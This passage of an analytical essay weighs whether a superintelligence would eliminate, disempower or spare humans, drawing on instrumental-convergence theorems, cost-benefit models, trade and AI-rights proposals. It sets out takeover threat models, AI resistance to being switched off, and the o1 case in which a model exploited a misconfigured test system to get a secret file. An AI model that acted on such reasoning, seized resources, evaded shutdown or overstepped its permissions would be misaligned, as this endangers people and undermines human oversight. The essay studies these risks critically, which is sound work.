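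The equation also shows why selection needs a population. A single agent has no differences for selection to act on, so the covariance is zero and the only remaining changes are those the agent makes to itself. A LessWrong commenter, who like Arbital took the orthogonality thesis to be about which minds are possible, said that it applied to a universe without competitors. The essay's author saw that condition as the important one. But a superintelligence that had eliminated all other agents would live in such a universe, unless rivals arose from its own parts.

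### Small, fast agents and the goal of existing

Selection might not favour intelligence even in a crowded world. A reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed to ants, which are very successful because they fit their environments so well. Small software agents could be even more successful, because they could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors more reliably than DNA allows. Huge numbers of these agents, mutating quickly, might outcompete much smarter ones.

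The author answered that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the universe, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a good reply about ants, but the objection was about things that evolve much faster. Humans have been changing bacteria's environment with antibiotics for decades, and resistant bacteria keep appearing. Another participant gave the better reply that a group combining simple replicators with very intelligent planners could beat a group of replicators alone. Selection would then preserve some highly intelligent agents without making everything more intelligent.

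In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that selection leads to a different final goal, which is simply to exist. He imagines several superintelligences that make paperclips. An error removes this goal from one of them. Because it no longer spends effort on paperclips, it becomes better at existing than the others and gradually displaces them. He compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. With skill the pencil may stand for some time, but a puff of wind eventually knocks it over.

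In this account, intelligence is valuable because it helps an AI survive. Berglas expects the surviving AIs to be good at becoming more intelligent, since smarter ones would get more hardware. But an agent that wants only to exist could stop increasing its intelligence once it was safe, like the agent that stopped at 4.6.

He also confuses what selection favours with what an agent wants. He describes existence as the real goal of an apple tree's genes. By the same reasoning, the real goal of humans would be to spread their genes, yet people use contraception. The 2026 essay itself mentions birth control and monasteries to show how far human values have moved from what selection favoured, which implies that AI values could do the same.

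The essay's author also doubts that a mind able to conquer the world could fail to notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replied that the mind would notice but not care. He knew that his own values were an accident of evolution, and he still cared about them.

### Whether competition goes on shaping values

All these selection arguments assume that competition keeps influencing what agents value. At present it does: a firm that valued leisure above everything would soon lose its customers. But an agent with enough foresight could avoid such losses by behaving as its most competitive rival would and using what it gained for its own purposes later. If every agent did this, competition would no longer favour one set of values over another.

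The best reason to doubt this is that an agent that improves itself, or sends copies to distant places, has to make sure the new versions share its goal. If it were content with any powerful successor, it could skip those checks, try riskier designs and spread faster. Countries have faced a similar choice with colonies. Britain lost control of its American colonies, which became more powerful than Britain and spread English around the world.

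Checking too little is also bad for an agent, because it could hand its power to successors that are nothing like it. Selection would therefore favour an intermediate amount of checking, which would depend on how quickly conditions changed. As long as the checking was imperfect, values would keep varying and competition could select among them.

How far competition shapes an AI's values depends on how superintelligence arrives. If one AI pulls far ahead and can keep its goal through every redesign, competition stops shaping its values at that point. The same would happen with many AIs if all of them could build successors with exactly their own goals. Values stay tied to competition only if many agents remain and none can copy its goals perfectly. Hendrycks adds that human coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the struggle.

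Even where the tie holds, it doesn't lead directly to valuing intelligence. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors are like has an advantage because it is easily satisfied. It might favour clever successors or numerous ones.

### Its own intelligence or everyone's

If a superintelligence does come to want intelligence for its own sake, the hopeful argument depends on whose intelligence it wants. It might care only about its own, or it might also value intelligence in others, as a teacher may be happiest when her pupils overtake her. An agent that cared only about its own mind would value a rival for helping to sharpen that mind, and would have no further interest in the rival's welfare.

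The selection arguments favour agents that keep their resources for themselves. An agent that spent its resources on making others more intelligent would strengthen its competitors and, on Hendrycks's account, lose ground to agents that kept theirs. Berglas sees little reason for an AI to keep even other AIs as allies. People cooperate because one person can do only so much, but an AI can copy itself onto any hardware that becomes free. It could run its own mind on another AI's computers and avoid the difficulty of working with that AI.

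An agent that valued intelligence wherever it occurred might still be a danger to humans. If the energy that supports one person could run a machine a thousand times as intelligent, an agent that wanted the most total intelligence would use the energy for the machine. One participant in the LessWrong discussion who was sympathetic to Land said she cared more about humans than about other animals largely because humans think better, and that she might value dogs as much as people if dogs were as clever. A superintelligence that judged by the same standard could value humans only as much as she now values dogs, or much less.

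Humans would be safer with an agent that wanted each existing mind to flourish and grow, but such an agent would have to care about the minds themselves, and none of the selection arguments gives a reason to expect that. Land welcomes the prospect of an AI that escapes human control and turns the solar system into computing machinery. When a reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* objected that a self-aware AI might value itself above humans in a conflict, its author agreed and added that he was not claiming peaceful coexistence was likely.

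## What a superintelligence would gain by removing weaker agents

A strong rival makes an agent's goal harder to reach, so the agent gains by removing that rival. Humans would be far weaker than a superintelligence, and most of them would not be trying to stop it, so the case for eliminating them rests on other gains. Judging premise 4 of the hopeful argument, that the benefit of having rivals outweighs the drawbacks and threats, requires weighing those gains.

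### Three motives and a side effect

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because the drives he listed will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People fill in tax returns without any urge to, because they want to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims. A superintelligence might remove humans for the same kind of practical reason.

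One reason to remove weaker agents is to free resources. Bostrom points out that with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use matter and energy from the rest of the universe to build defences and run computers that plan the planet's future. Human bodies, farmland and sunlight could be used in the same way.

A superintelligence might also remove weaker agents because they currently threaten it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even an AI with a minor task therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom notes that humans might be threats to a superintelligence and are certainly resources it could use.

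A third reason, from the AI researcher Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might hurt the first even if the people never could. Soares thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to protect everything the AI builds from whatever they produce next.

People could also die without the AI having any reason to kill them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied to Soares that rapid industry would more plausibly wreck the climate first. Simple physics supports him. Earth absorbs about $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, while humans use about $2\times10^{13}$ watts. If energy use on the surface grew 600-fold, the waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. A planet's radiating temperature rises with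 the fourth root of the power it emits, so Earth would warm by about 6 °C even without extra greenhouse gas. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point in a little over nine years.

### A model of an indifferent agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into theorems. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions. Its utility is the sum of a separate score for each region, and resources taken from one region can pay for actions in another. Suppose humans live in region $h$. The most that the state of this region can matter to the agent is

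$$\Delta u_h=\max_{s,s'}\left|U_h(s)-U_h(s')\right|$$

where $U_h(s)$ is the agent's score for region $h$ in state $s$. An indifferent agent has $\Delta u_h=0$.

Let $u$ be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without outside resources, and $u^*$ a total it can reach there with resources from region $h$. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that collecting these resources pays back whatever it uses, as a solar panel pays back the energy that went into making it. They prove that if

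$$u^*>u+\Delta u_h$$

then every optimal plan takes something from the human region. Caring about humans a little is not enough if the resources are worth more.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates how an agent can gain by consuming humans' resources. Its model universe is made of cells that each hold a 0, a 1 or an X, which marks a used-up cell. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the human region contains 0110, the agent's region contains 0000, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region. Without touching the humans' cells, it can burn two of its own and turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the four human cells instead, it can turn all four of its own into 1s, for a score of 4.

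An agent that wants 1s in the human region as well doesn't leave the humans alone either. It turns cells there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0, though the humans may have preferred to keep 0110.

The general theorem is weaker than this example suggests. An agent "takes something" from a region if it gains even one new resource there, so a single solar panel in the Sahara would count. In the example, the agent burns every human cell because all cells yield the same energy and reaching them uses up no resources. In a real case, the last few resources in a region might not be worth collecting.

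Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent's interest in Earth's resources depends on whether they are worth more than the effort of getting them. Sceptics often object that there is far more energy elsewhere, but the two reply that an agent can take both. They estimate that an average square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds about $10^8$ joules in living things. Burning the biosphere would therefore provide a one-time supply of energy equal to about ten days of sunlight on land, which the Sun puts out in roughly 40 millionths of a second. That energy might speed up an AI that had only just begun to expand, but it would hardly matter to one that already had the Sun's output.

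Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the same objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight could reach Earth would give up about the same share of its energy as $77 is of $170 billion, then the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he doesn't send it to everyone who would like it. Similarly, the small size of the loss would matter to the AI only if it wanted, at least a little, to let Earth have the sunlight.

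### A rule for sparing or removing

We can put these considerations into one rule. A superintelligence that weighs gains and losses will spare an agent if

$$b+k>r+qL$$

- $b$ is the benefit of keeping the agent, including anything it offers in trade and any concern the superintelligence has for it.
- $k$ is the cost of removing it.
- $r$ is the value of the resources it uses.
- $q$ is the chance that it causes a serious loss.
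- $L$ is the size of that loss.

All except $q$ are shares of everything the superintelligence has or expects to have. Suppose at first that this is the output of the Sun. Earth has a radius of $6.37\times10^6$ metres and is $1.496\times10^{11}$ metres from the Sun, so it intercepts

$$r=\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi D^2}=\left(\frac{6.37\times10^{6}}{2\times1.496\times10^{11}}\right)^2\approx4.5\times10^{-10}$$

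Suppose that humans, if left alone, have a one-in-a-million chance of making the superintelligence lose 1% of everything. The expected loss is then $qL=10^{-6}\times0.01=10^{-8}$, about 22 times the value of the sunlight. The risk would outweigh the sunlight if the chance were above about one in 22 million.

The one-in-a-million chance is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much danger humans would pose. But the calculation shows why resources may be the weaker reason for elimination. If the superintelligence expected to control all of the roughly 100 billion stars in our galaxy, Earth's sunlight would fall to about $4.5\times10^{-21}$ of the total. The expected loss from leaving humans alive would stay at $10^{-8}$ if they could still make it lose 1% of everything, perhaps by building a second superintelligence that spread from star to star. If they could damage only the Solar System,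 the expected loss would shrink in proportion to the sunlight and would still be 22 times as large.

The benefit $b$ can also be negative. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt mentions that an AI might want to kill people, or alter them beyond recognition, because humans featured so heavily in its training, though he thinks this is unlikely.

### The cost of waiting

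Sparing humans may also slow the superintelligence down, because it would have to expand in ways that kept Earth habitable. If the delay costs $d$, the rule becomes

$$b+k>r+qL+d$$

Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay the AI by probably less than a month, and Christiano also thinks a month is more likely than a year. For an AI that never left the Solar System, a month is a tiny part of the five billion years the Sun has left. An AI that spread between galaxies would permanently lose some of them to the delay, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt puts that loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could ever have. The sunlight is negligible on that scale, so he regards delay as the main loss of resources.

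An impatient AI would weigh a delay very differently. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the total value it could gain by about 0.08%.

| What sparing humans costs an AI that has only the Sun | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| A month's delay, if the AI is patient | $1.7\times10^{-11}$ |
| Earth's sunlight | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1% | $10^{-8}$ |
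| A month's delay, if the AI discounts the future by 1% a year | $8.4\times10^{-4}$ |

For the impatient AI, delay matters over 80,000 times as much as the threat. A race against other AIs would have a similar effect, because a few days' lead might decide who got most of the resources. But Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes an AI less likely to seize power, because it would care less about rewards that came after a long struggle and might prefer a quick deal with humans.

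In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that humans would die merely as a by-product of an AI's industry, because they would fight back. Unless they lost all their power almost at once, the AI would have to deal with their resistance long before its industry boiled the oceans. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, whereas Greenblatt gives more weight to outcomes in between.

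### What each argument assumes

The arguments for elimination depend on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not affect another.

| Argument | Goals without limit? | No concern for humans? | Near-certain success? | No cheaper way to make humans harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing resources | Needed, since an AI with enough gains nothing from more | Needed, since slight concern could outweigh the sunlight | Needed, since the gain is too small to justify much risk | Not needed, since harmless people use sunlight too |
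| Removing a present threat | Not needed, since people could also stop a small errand | Concern must be worth less than the danger | The attempt must be safer than leaving people alone | Needed |
| Preventing a second superintelligence | Not needed, but the goal must extend into the future | Concern must be worth less than the danger | The attempt must be safer than leaving people alone | Needed |
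| Side effects of industry | Usually needed, since a small industry would not ruin Earth | Needed, since slight concern could pay for precautions | People must be unable to stop the expansion | Not needed, since harmless people would die too |

If an attempt to kill everyone fails with probability $f$, and the AI loses everything if it fails, then $k$ is at least $f$. In the example, sunlight and threat together come to about $1.05\times10^{-8}$, so a patient AI that gained nothing else from killing people would need a chance of failure below about one in 100 million for the attempt to be worthwhile.

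An AI that confident would be so powerful that humans could hardly threaten it, which makes $q$ smaller too. A weaker AI has more to fear from humans, but is also more likely to lose if it attacks them. Christiano thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, while for a very powerful one the benefit would be negligible. The argument that humans could build a second superintelligence avoids part of this difficulty, because even an AI that could easily defeat humans might have reason to fear what they built.

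### Critics of instrumental convergence

These arguments rely on Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental ones. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the claim in *Instrumental Divergence* by asking which choices a rational agent would favour if its desires were picked at random. He found a tendency to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open, but not the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that rationality gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. His result weakens the argument from resources more than it weakens the argument from threats, since an agent that wants to leave less to chance may still have a reason to disarm people who could interfere.

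Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* criticises attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, including one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. He describes instrumental convergence as roughly the claim that many kinds of agent will find power useful and will therefore pursue it. A theorem about optimal plans mainly helps to show that power is useful, not that a real system with limited time and knowledge would find the optimal plan or follow it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can't predict what a particular limited system would do, but they argue that a powerful system that nearly maximises its utility would probably also strip a region of resources if it could work out how.

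The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that advanced systems need to be maximisers (*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, 2022). She describes a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to get houses tidied. Similarly, an AI could plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and never consider rewiring customers' brains. If maximisers tend to cause disasters, companies also have a commercial reason to prefer milder systems.

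Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to push companies beyond mild AI, because a mild AI that can't solve hard problems earns less than one that can. Even if one company stopped there, others would not. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 in which the program the model was meant to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program and get the secret file. This is evidence that training can produce persistence in unexpected circumstances. But o1 was still pursuing its assigned task, so the episode doesn't show that it wanted resources for anything else.

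Yudkowsky also argues that mildness may not last. A mild AI, which accepts any plan that is good enough, might build a second AI that maximises the same goal, since that would be good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same problem. A threshold alone therefore doesn't rule out dangerous plans, though a mild AI might just as well choose one of the many harmless plans that also meet it.

Grace's other objections each affect a different part of the case.

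- A person who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time saving up to invest in better chess-playing. An AI that cares only about the near future likewise has little use for distant stars, or for preventing a superintelligence that people might build in ten years. It might still disable somebody who was about to switch it off. Grace accepts that developers could give AIs long-term goals, deliberately or by accident.
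- An AI's values might differ from ours only slightly, and humans differ from each other too. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out one component of human values, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving the nose out of a face would ruin the face, but image generators that learn from examples almost never do that.
- Greater intelligence may not be enough to overpower humanity. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, and adding the brilliant John von Neumann did not reduce it to an afternoon. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat cleverer than one person would be no match for a whole society.

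The point about the Manhattan Project is strongest against a single system slightly above human level. A superintelligence is by definition far above that level, and a million copies of it could form a society. Grace agrees that AIs would probably be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating.

The dispute about values is harder to settle. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contains a parable about an AI whose training left it with a mixture of drives. The AI burns every human for fuel, takes the hydrogen out of the Sun, and tears apart the stars of young alien civilisations. It then fills the galaxies with human-shaped puppets that perform for nobody. Its values plainly came from human data, but the result is still worthless to humans.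 Learned values could go wrong in this way, but a parable isn't evidence of how likely that is. Grace's comparison has a weakness too, because people can see at once that a face has no nose, but an AI's values might look right until it had the power to act on them fully.

### Killing people or making them harmless

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the central worry as AI's default incentives to *disempower* humans, which need not mean killing them. A superintelligence concerned about threats could take away people's weapons and computer chips and otherwise leave them alone, confine them to one region or to shelters, or preserve only a small population or scans of people's brains. Any of these might make humans harmless, so the arguments from threats don't by themselves favour elimination.

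Soares objects that humans would try to get round any system of surveillance, and asks why an AI should leave "clever antagonists" behind it. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources, and reduce the chance of serious trouble from them to much less than one in a billion. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about $3.8\times10^{14}$ watts, or nearly 48 kilowatts for guarding each of eight billion people. Another commenter suggested that an AI would have the resources for several superintelligent police officers per person.

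Shelters would also free most of the sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food is inefficient, so the table below includes a thousand times as much energy as the bodies use. It also uses Christiano's upper limits for the resources guarding would use and how well it would work, and again treats serious trouble as a 1% loss.

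| Treatment of humans | Energy they use | Guarding | Remaining risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left free on Earth | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0 | $10^{-8}$ | $1.05\times10^{-8}$ |
| Guarded on Earth | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-11}$ | $4.6\times10^{-10}$ |
| Guarded in shelters | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-11}$ | $1.3\times10^{-11}$ |
| Killed | 0 | 0 | 0 | The cost of killing them |

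Guarding people on Earth removes about 96% of what an AI loses by leaving them free, and the largest remaining loss is then sunlight rather than the threat people pose. Sheltering them removes nearly all of the rest. Disempowering people might also fail, so the estimate for killing them should include only the extra loss from going further. That loss could be close to zero for an AI already in full control but substantial for one still gaining control, because people who expect to die have nothing to lose by fighting. Greenblatt adds that an AI might need human allies for a while.

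If killing people takes no extra resources and keeping them has no benefit, even $1.3\times10^{-11}$ is too much to give up, and the superintelligence kills them. If it values their survival slightly more than that, it keeps them. Christiano therefore thinks the dispute depends on whether an AI would care about humans even a tiny amount. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on the environment, on animals and on gods many of them don't believe in. An AI with a similarly messy mix of preferences might use a trillionth of its resources on us.

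Soares thinks that making an AI care a little about humans, and keep caring as it grows more capable, would be almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He finds it fairly plausible that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans, but it might then replace us with a version it preferred. Humans who decided to preserve nature might likewise redesign it, for example to stop wild animals from suffering.

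If an AI seized power, Greenblatt estimates, there is about an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, counting motives that come from bargains with others. Because that motive might be too weak, and because the takeover itself might kill people, he puts the chance of extinction at 25% and expects about half of all living people to die. One reader accepted most of his reasoning but put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15%. Both sets of figures are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the whole topic very speculative.

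## What a superintelligence would lose by removing humans and other agents

On the figures used above, leaving humans free on Earth would reduce a superintelligence's expected resources by only about one part in 100 million, and guarding them would make the loss much smaller. A benefit of that size would be enough to save humans, and they might provide it by working, being worth studying or resisting the superintelligence. It might also spare them for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, such as slight kindness or a suspicion that somebody more powerful is watching.

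### What an hour of human work is worth

The usual argument for trade between unequal partners is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. A partner who is worse at everything can still be worth trading with, because the better partner's time has more valuable uses. For example, a superintelligence that is better than humans at both designs and repairs could still gain by leaving repairs to humans if an hour of its time is worth more when spent on designs.

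| | Designs in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Human | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

If they trade one design for every two repairs, both gain. The human makes 10 repairs and receives 5 designs, but would have produced only 1 design working alone. The superintelligence gives the human 5 designs but can make 10 more in the time it would have spent on those repairs, for a net gain of 5.

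But the human also needs food, space and energy during that hour. If the superintelligence could have turned those resources into 50 designs, it loses 45 on balance by keeping the human. A lower wage can't close the gap, because even a human who worked for nothing would save it only 10 designs. In general, if a human makes $h$ repairs an hour, each repair would take the superintelligence away from $o$ designs, the price is $\pi$ designs per repair, and the human's resources could produce $g$ designs, keeping the human pays only if

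$$h(o-\pi)>g$$

Ricardo's argument shows that the left side can be positive, but it doesn't cover the right side because it assumes that both partners survive and keep what they own. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, since a horse's work may be worth less than its hay. It also did not stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land, which could be worth more to the Europeans than trade with the people living on it.

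Yudkowsky adds that a seller needs the buyer to have no cheaper supplier. You can't get $77 from Bernard Arnault for an Oreo, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence's other suppliers would include anything it could build. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects it to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment.

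A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI alignment through comparative advantage* made the related objection that an AI, unlike a human worker, isn't a fixed size. In the table, the superintelligence gives up a design for each repair because it has no spare time in the hour. If it can run another copy of itself, it no longer has to choose between designs and repairs, and the only question is whether a given amount of matter and energy does more as a human or as a copy.

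### Energy, chips and contracts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about trade, but they agree that it depends on what the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and needs somebody to maintain its servers. They concede that an AI short of energy would seize the power supply and let humans starve, because feeding and heating people would leave less energy for finding primes. An AI short of computer chips would do better to hire people for the maintenance, because people don't need chips to live. It could pay them in energy or vaccine formulas. This arrangement could last however intelligent the AI became, as long as it always had a valuable use for one more chip and people didn't compete with it for chips.

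That may well be true of the early years. Humanity uses about 2,500 watts per person, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700. One person's energy could therefore run three or four H100s, but an AI without spare chips couldn't use it. Factories make chips from common materials and energy, though, so an AI with enough time could use spare energy to make more of them. Energy would then become the scarce resource.

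Weaker AIs would be in a worse position than humans here, because a superintelligence could wipe the chips they run on and install itself, but it can't install itself on a human brain.

Trade also requires each side to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein describe the present relationship between humans and advanced AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides leave each other alone, each scores 3,000, and if both attack, each scores 1,000. If only one attacks, it scores 5,000 and the other scores nothing, so each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

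Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and an ordinary court could deal with cheating by either side. In their model, each side earns 3 points per deal, so after 1,667 deals each has 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. They would not give AIs the right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep secrets, since any of these could upset the balance of power.

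One weakness of the model is that it treats a later deal as worth as much as an earlier one. Discounting can make trade the worse choice however many deals follow, though Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just raise the number required. If each deal is worth a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, an endless series is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, trade is the better choice only if the AI discounts the future by less than about 20% a year. With one deal a year, the limit is 0.06%.

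Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium. A side that expects the other to attack scores 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so the new rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. The payoffs are also the same for both sides, which fits a contest between rough equals, but a superintelligence that was sure to win would have no reason to fear an attack or a human court.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side could replace the other with machines, whereas a superintelligence might be able to replace humans that way.

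### Ants, bees and hens

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do useful work for us, but we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay. People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often compare us to ants, but an AI could tell us what it wants and promise to pay. Cleaning is one example of the work ants could do. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, which Grace guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day, so they might clean the floor for $5, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

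Even an agent with no skills can trade if it can communicate, because it can agree to get out of the way. If ants would leave a kitchen when asked, we could put honey in the garden for them and save ourselves the trouble of killing them. Humans could likewise offer not to resist. That offer would be worth as much to a superintelligence as avoiding their resistance, which might be a lot at first and very little later. Grace accepts that AIs may eventually be able to do everything humans can, whereas ants can still do many things we can't. But she doubts that AIs will reach that point at the same moment they become very powerful.

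Other optimists compare humans alongside a superintelligence to bees. Humans could probably wipe out bees, but we protect them because they pollinate our crops and would be hard to replace. So the weaker side can still be useful despite a huge difference in power, but its position depends on there being no replacement that takes fewer resources. Soares makes the same point about cows, whose numbers might collapse if laboratories learned to grow meat well.

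*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, a 2023 LessWrong post, compares humans with farm animals, which people bred in great numbers instead of hunting to extinction. The comparison horrified one reader. Egg producers kill male chicks at birth because they will never lay eggs, and the reader feared that an AI would breed humans who were smart enough to repair it but not to fight it. Being useful in this way would preserve the species but do little for most individuals.

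### Whether a curious mind would need living people

The main argument of *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* is that an AI whose only goal is to learn and grow would protect humans because they are sources of information, variety and challenge. The post adds that such an AI might even prevent nuclear wars and engineered plagues. Elon Musk has made a shorter version of the argument since 2023. He thinks an AI that wants to understand the universe would keep humanity because humanity is an interesting part of it.

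A superintelligence could preserve much of what is interesting about us without keeping us alive. A human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes. Storing everyone's would take about six billion gigabytes, and far less after compression, since people's genomes are nearly identical. Many other facts could be learned from a sample. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate the share who hold some opinion to within about one percentage point, and questioning the other eight billion would add little. But samples often miss rare things. If one person in a million has a certain ability, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of including nobody who has it.

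Neither records nor samples would include the books that people haven't written yet. To get those, a superintelligence would have to let humanity continue or simulate it. It might be able to simulate people accurately, but the simulated people might also be conscious, in which case the superintelligence would have moved humanity onto computers instead of doing without it. If accurate simulation needed more energy than living people do, a curious superintelligence would have a good reason to keep people alive.

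Even so, curiosity would lead a superintelligence to keep humans only if they interested it more than any other use of the same resources. It might learn more by turning Earth's metals into telescopes, or by designing new kinds of minds and watching what they did. A few thousand people might satisfy its curiosity just as well as eight billion.

An AI could also be curious about people without wishing them well, just as scientists are curious about mice but few of the mice benefit. A reader of the post suggested that a curious AI might learn what it could from contented humans while it still needed them, then put them into awful situations because those were new.

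A more modest reason to wait is that extinction can't be undone. On the earlier estimate, guarding people in shelters would use or put at risk about $1.3\times10^{-11}$ of what a superintelligence had. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that living humans would later prove to be worth 2% of everything it had, the expected benefit of keeping them would be $2\times10^{-11}$, which is more than the estimated loss. Frozen embryos and brain scans would preserve much of that option with fewer resources.

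### How long humans could be rivals

Premise 5 of the hopeful argument is that humans are among the agents that can help a superintelligence grow by competing with it. To do this, they would have to win occasionally. In the Elo system used to rate chess players, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a superintelligence started with the same rating as humanity and gained 100 points a month, humans would win about 1% of contests after eight months and 0.1% after a year. By then it could learn hardly anything from the results.

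In chess, this period lasted about eighteen years. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and in 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to a leading program without winning a game. In Go, it lasted about fifteen months. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015 and lost one of five games to Lee Sedol the following March. By January 2017, its successor had won 60 games and lost none. Humans might last longer against a superintelligence because the world has many more ways to win than a board game, but a superintelligence is by definition already far ahead.

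The ring attack on KataGo is the best evidence that weaker players can remain useful as opponents. A human used it to beat a program that was otherwise much stronger than any person. Human minds evolved, so they may not share the blind spots of a trained mind. But a program found the attack first, and a superintelligence could also look for such weaknesses itself. KataGo also wasn't training while the attackers learned, whereas a superintelligence could keep improving.

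A superintelligence could also give humans a head start, as strong Go players give weaker ones handicap stones. The games might then be close, but it could also adjust the difficulty of games against its own copies. If it wants an outsider's view of its mistakes, it doesn't need rivals, because a few people with no power could read its plans and point out the flaws.

Soares expects the first superintelligence to remove humans because they could become formidable again by building a second one. If they did, the second superintelligence would be the rival, and the first would no longer need the humans. Premise 5 is therefore hardest to satisfy for a mind far beyond ours, which is the case most important to the hopeful argument. Humans may be real opponents for a while to an AI near their own level, but once they stop being a challenge, the AI can still change its mind about keeping them.

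### Slight concern for weaker creatures

An AI seems likely to benefit less and less from human labour, information and opposition, so its most lasting reason to spare people may be that it cares about them a little. Christiano argues from humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know. He thinks they would collectively give up much more than a millionth of their resources to protect the wishes of weaker creatures. An AI could be a million times less kind and still spend a trillionth of its resources on us.

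He also thinks that an AI with many separate preferences has many chances to be kind. If it had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being the right sort of concern for humans, the chance of at least one being right would be $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. This estimate depends heavily on the preferences being independent, and a training method that discouraged one such preference would probably discourage the others.

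As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky's reply is that human kindness depended on many accidents. For instance, our ancestors traded favours, were too stupid to keep exact track of favours and kinship, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano argues that if so many things made humans kinder, other minds probably have some such influences of their own. AI systems, for example, learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and their training rewards them for treating people well.

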